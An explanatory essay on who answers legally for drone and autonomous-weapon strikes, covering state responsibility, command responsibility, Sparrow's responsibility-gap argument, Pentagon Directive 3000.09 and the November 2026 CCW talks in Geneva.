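A state is responsible for what its organs do, including its army, police and ministries. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out this rule in 2001 in articles that courts widely follow. The state is responsible even if a soldier exceeded his authority or ignored his orders. The same rule covers a private company that a statute has given government powers, such as running a prison.

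It is harder to hold a state responsible for groups with no official status. In the 1980s the United States supported the contras, rebels who were trying to overthrow the government of Nicaragua, and Nicaragua sued it in the International Court of Justice. The court found in 1986 that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras and helped to plan their operations. But it held that the United States was not responsible for the contras' crimes, because Nicaragua had not shown that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them. The court still ruled against the United States for its own conduct, including arming the rebels and mining Nicaragua's harbours.

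In 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia loosened the test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of abusing and killing civilians. Some of the charges applied only in a war between states, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was acting for Yugoslavia. They held that an organised armed group acts for a state if the state has "overall control" of it. A state has overall control if it supports the group and helps to organise or plan its general military activity, even if it doesn't direct any particular attack.

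The International Court of Justice rejected this looser test for state responsibility in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It said overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a war was international, but was too broad for deciding whether a state had to answer for a group's crimes. It found that Serbia had not had effective control of the Srebrenica massacre but had broken its duty to try to prevent it. Victims who want compensation from a state therefore usually have to prove effective control, and a government can make this difficult by leaving the details to the group it supports.

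### A contractor's drone

Suppose a government hires a foreign company to fly armed drones over the farmer's valley, where rebels are hiding. The pilots are civilians in an office, and their commands travel over a satellite network owned by a firm in a third country. One morning a pilot fires on a pickup truck and kills six farm workers.

Whether the government is responsible depends on its arrangement with the contractor.

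| Arrangement | Effective control? | Overall control? | Is the government responsible for the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statute gives the company military powers | No need to show it | No need to show it | Yes, even if the pilot exceeded his orders |
| The ministry tells the pilot to hit the truck | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The ministry plans the campaign, and the company picks the targets | Disputable | Probably | Depends on whether the ministry directed that morning's operation |
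| The ministry pays the company and leaves everything to it | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not, but it may be responsible for failing to protect people in its territory |

In the third row, the ministry's lawyers would say that each strike was a separate operation and that the company ran this one. The families' lawyers would reply that the ministry had ordered the whole morning's patrol. To prove that, they would need the contract, the mission orders and the drone's log, which the government and the company hold. In Haiti, where the government has not published the chain of command for its drone task force, a claimant might not even be able to find out who was in command.

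The network firm carried the pilot's command to fire and could have cut the link. That alone doesn't make the firm's home state responsible, because a state is generally responsible for a private company's acts only if it instructs or controls the company. The home state could share responsibility if it ordered the firm to keep the service running while knowing that the contractor was killing civilians. For the same reason, it matters legally who slowed Starshield over Ukraine in October 2026. If the White House directed the slowdown, the United States would be responsible for any resulting breach of its obligations, whereas a decision by Musk alone would be harder to attribute to the state.

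The six families could not take even a strong claim to the International Court of Justice themselves, because only states can sue there. Their government would have to take up the case, but in this example it hired the contractor. The families would have to try their national courts or a regional human rights court, if their country belongs to one.

### Who could go to prison?

If the pilot could see that the people in the truck were farm workers, he committed a war crime by firing, and so did anyone who ordered him to. Superiors who gave no such order can also be guilty under the rule of command responsibility. For a military commander, Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires a prosecutor to prove that:

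- the people who committed the crime were under the commander's effective command and control, or effective authority and control
- the commander knew about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, stop them or report them for prosecution
- the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control the subordinates properly

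Here, a commander has effective control if he can in practice prevent or punish his subordinates' crimes, whether or not he was directing the operation. The term had a different meaning in Nicaragua's case. Suppose the company's head of operations had watched videos of the same pilot killing civilians in two attacks in the previous month, and had left him on the roster. If she was in effect acting as a military commander, she could be guilty of the third attack without having ordered it. Civilian managers are harder to convict, because they must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

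Distance from the troops can help a commander's defence in court. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, led a militia that murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The International Criminal Court convicted him as a commander in 2016, but its appeals judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two. They held, among other things, that the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate troops in a foreign country. The head of a drone unit would have trouble using this argument, because she can watch a recording of every strike.

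Command responsibility is a poor fit for autonomous weapons because it depends on a subordinate's crime, and a machine can't commit one. If an autonomous drone had killed the six workers, prosecutors would have to charge the person who launched it for his own crime and prove what he knew and intended at the time.

### Is anyone to blame for what an autonomous weapon does?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that there may be nobody we can fairly blame for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. He imagined an aircraft with advanced artificial intelligence deliberately bombing a column of soldiers who had made it clear they wanted to surrender, and considered who might be responsible.

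The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, they can't predict what it will do later. The commander who sent it knew the risk, as an artillery officer knows that a shell may land in the wrong place. But Sparrow thought that the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander for a choice he didn't make and couldn't foresee. The machine can't be responsible either, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, whom adults don't fully control but who are too young to answer for what they do.

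Sparrow believed that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths. He concluded that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

The usual answer is that the people who deploy the weapon are responsible. A commander who releases a weapon without being able to predict its targets has already done something wrong, just as a zookeeper who opens a tiger's cage in a crowded park can't excuse himself by saying that the tiger chose whom to bite. States seem to agree, and an ICRC legal adviser told NPR, in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), that the commander remains accountable and that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law.

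This reply covers reckless commanders, who are probably the greatest danger to outsiders, but not a careful commander whose well-tested weapon fails in a way nobody could have foreseen. An artillery shell with a hidden crack can also fail that way, though, and few people think armies should give up artillery for that reason. Sparrow's argument is strongest if such failures become common as machines learn more for themselves.

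The gap is wider in criminal law than in morality. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that international criminal law generally requires intent connected with a specific attack, so prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills someone unforeseeably while nobody is watching. If jamming has cut the link, investigators may never learn what the drone's sensors detected. Some national courts can punish recklessness or negligence, which are easier to prove. A claim against the state does not require a conviction, since the state is responsible for its army's attacks.

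Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties on states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. He notes that the draft rules before the CCW conference gave these companies no responsibility. Liability might also change how suppliers bargain, because a company that had to compensate the six families would have a financial reason to insist on limits like those Anthropic wanted.

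A person chose each victim at Kherson, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Sparrow describes. But the victims had no court that could have the operators arrested.

### What the Pentagon requires of itself

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, contains the most detailed public rules on armed robots of any major military power. Besides the limits on time, area and software changes, it requires engineers to test weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Operators must be able to understand the controls, and the people who authorise or use a weapon must follow the laws of war and their rules of engagement.

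Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the forces receive it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the officials' review if there is an urgent military need, but not the separate review by lawyers.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) points out that many states have a treaty duty to review whether new weapons are lawful. The duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified. These reviews can catch a weapon that is bound to kill indiscriminately. However, a government's own lawyers carry them out, usually in secret, and they can't tell whether a commander will later aim a lawful weapon at farm workers.

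The directive's central requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is deliberately flexible. American officials have said in Geneva that no single level suits every weapon and situation. Some flexibility is sensible, because a ship's crew can't deliberate over each incoming missile. But the directive doesn't specify how recent the judgment must be, or how much the person must know about the target. A commander who released a weapon at 6:00am could claim to have exercised judgment over its strike on a digger at 7:40am.

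The Defense Department's directive also doesn't address bad judgment by the people authorized to use the weapon. If the president and the chain of command want an unlawful attack, they can carry it out with a weapon that allows all the human judgment the directive requires. It binds only the Defense Department, so it doesn't cover the CIA or the police. Because it is department policy and not a statute, the secretary of defense can change it without a vote in Congress, though he has to notify Congress within thirty days.

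### Geneva, November 2026

Binding international rules could cover more armies and be harder to change. From 16 to 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate such rules. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

A UN transcript records the chair of the expert group presenting its final report, which the group had adopted by consensus on 4 September. The most detailed account of the report and the conference is *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. According to the site, the report calls for a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on a weapon's targets, duration, scale and area, and the ability for people to stop the weapon where feasible. It also states that responsibility for using the weapon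 cannot pass to a machine.

Reaching agreement meant weakening the draft. РБК-Украина's *Россия не сняла возражений* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending it in September and removed a requirement for a person to check targets selected by AI before a strike. The ICRC complained that the experts had restated general principles without agreeing on any specific prohibition.

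#### What each side wanted

The United States wanted non-binding guidelines. It argued in a paper of 4 November that states could update guidelines as technology changed and apply them at once, without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty. It also said that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) had already argued that existing law applies in full and that states should clarify it by looking at how armies have used autonomy.

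Russia also opposed binding rules, and it held up the conference. On the first day, it objected to observers such as the European Union and campaign groups taking part in the debate, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. This blocked the agenda, which the conference never adopted. Russia's delegate had promised "full, positive and constructive support", but diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately wasting time, while the Americans were looking for a compromise.

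Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol, with a draft ready in 2027. They argued that states could settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of discussing them again first. By August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

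Reports conflict on where France and Germany stand. WGCU listed both among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while РБК-Украина, citing the Guardian, put them among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. The reports could both be right if the two governments supported a treaty in principle but preferred something weaker when they had to choose, but the published accounts don't settle this.

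The ICRC asked for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people would help a farmer most, because it would apply no matter which army had launched the weapon or how well its software could tell a farmer from a fighter.

#### The October vote

A few weeks earlier, supporters of binding rules had won a vote in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. On 29 October the committee called on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

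The resolution could not bind the CCW's parties. It showed that few states disagreed with the majority, but those few included some that build and use the most advanced weapons.

#### The text they adopted

The final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, instructs the expert group to draw up an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to set out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put those laws into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs developing. It must report in 2028 and recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

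Yeni Safak, citing the conference president, reports that the parties agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The table compares the decision with the earlier proposals, as reported by 日本時事新聞.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
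| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision | An instrument, binding or not | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

This goes slightly further than the previous mandate, under which the group could write only the "elements" of an instrument. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reports. One campaigner called it a "nothing burger". Nakamitsu is right that a treaty remains possible, but the United States or Russia can block progress towards one in 2028.

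States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did with landmines in the 1990s after the CCW had produced only partial limits. WGCU notes that the United States never joined the resulting Ottawa Convention but over time stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore influence armies that stay out of it. But it would legally bind only the states that joined, and those flying the most autonomous weapons probably would not join.

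### A human in control, but whose?

The talks in Geneva have mostly been about whether a human controls a weapon, and how closely. Suppose a general overthrows his government and takes over its autonomous drones. His officers now set the drones' targets, areas and time limits, and can switch them off. The drones may meet the experts' technical measures as well as they did before the coup. If he orders an attack on civilians, he breaks the existing laws of war, but so would a general who ordered the same attack with remote-controlled drones, which the talks don't cover.

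The attacks at Kherson suggest that even the human check the Americans and Russians had removed would have protected the farmer only from a mistake, not from a controller who targeted him on purpose.

There has been some discussion of who gets the weapons. Anews reports that the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminal organisations unless states ban them. A ban applies to all controllers, so it is a poor way to choose between them, but that is an advantage for people who don't trust any of them.

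Other law does distinguish between recipients of weapons. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 forbids member states to export covered weapons if they know the buyer would use them for genocide, crimes against humanity or attacks on civilians. Russia has not joined, the United States signed but never ratified it, and the treaty doesn't cover the ordinary camera drones that Russian units modified at Kherson.

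### Would the new rules cover the police?

Rules made under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would probably not cover riots or isolated acts of violence. When the parties extended the convention to civil wars in 2001, they expressly excluded both. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, also placed its definition "within the scope of the application of the CCW", though the phrase was still in brackets. In a 2024 submission, the United States described the expert group as focusing on the laws of war.

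A protocol could therefore restrict autonomous weapons on a battlefield without stopping a government from using the same weapons against a demonstration. In Haiti, it would apply only if the fighting with the gangs counted as an armed conflict, and the drones there have human pilots anyway.

A treaty made outside the CCW could go further. States that join the Ottawa Convention promise never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", which includes police operations. A similar ban on autonomous weapons that target people would protect citizens from their own government as well as from foreign armies.

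Human rights groups have good reason to want this, because a repressive government would need only crude targeting. WGCU describes their fear that someone could program a swarm of drones to kill everyone carrying a poster. Killing protesters this way in peacetime would already violate the human rights limits on police force, but a CCW protocol would probably not apply.
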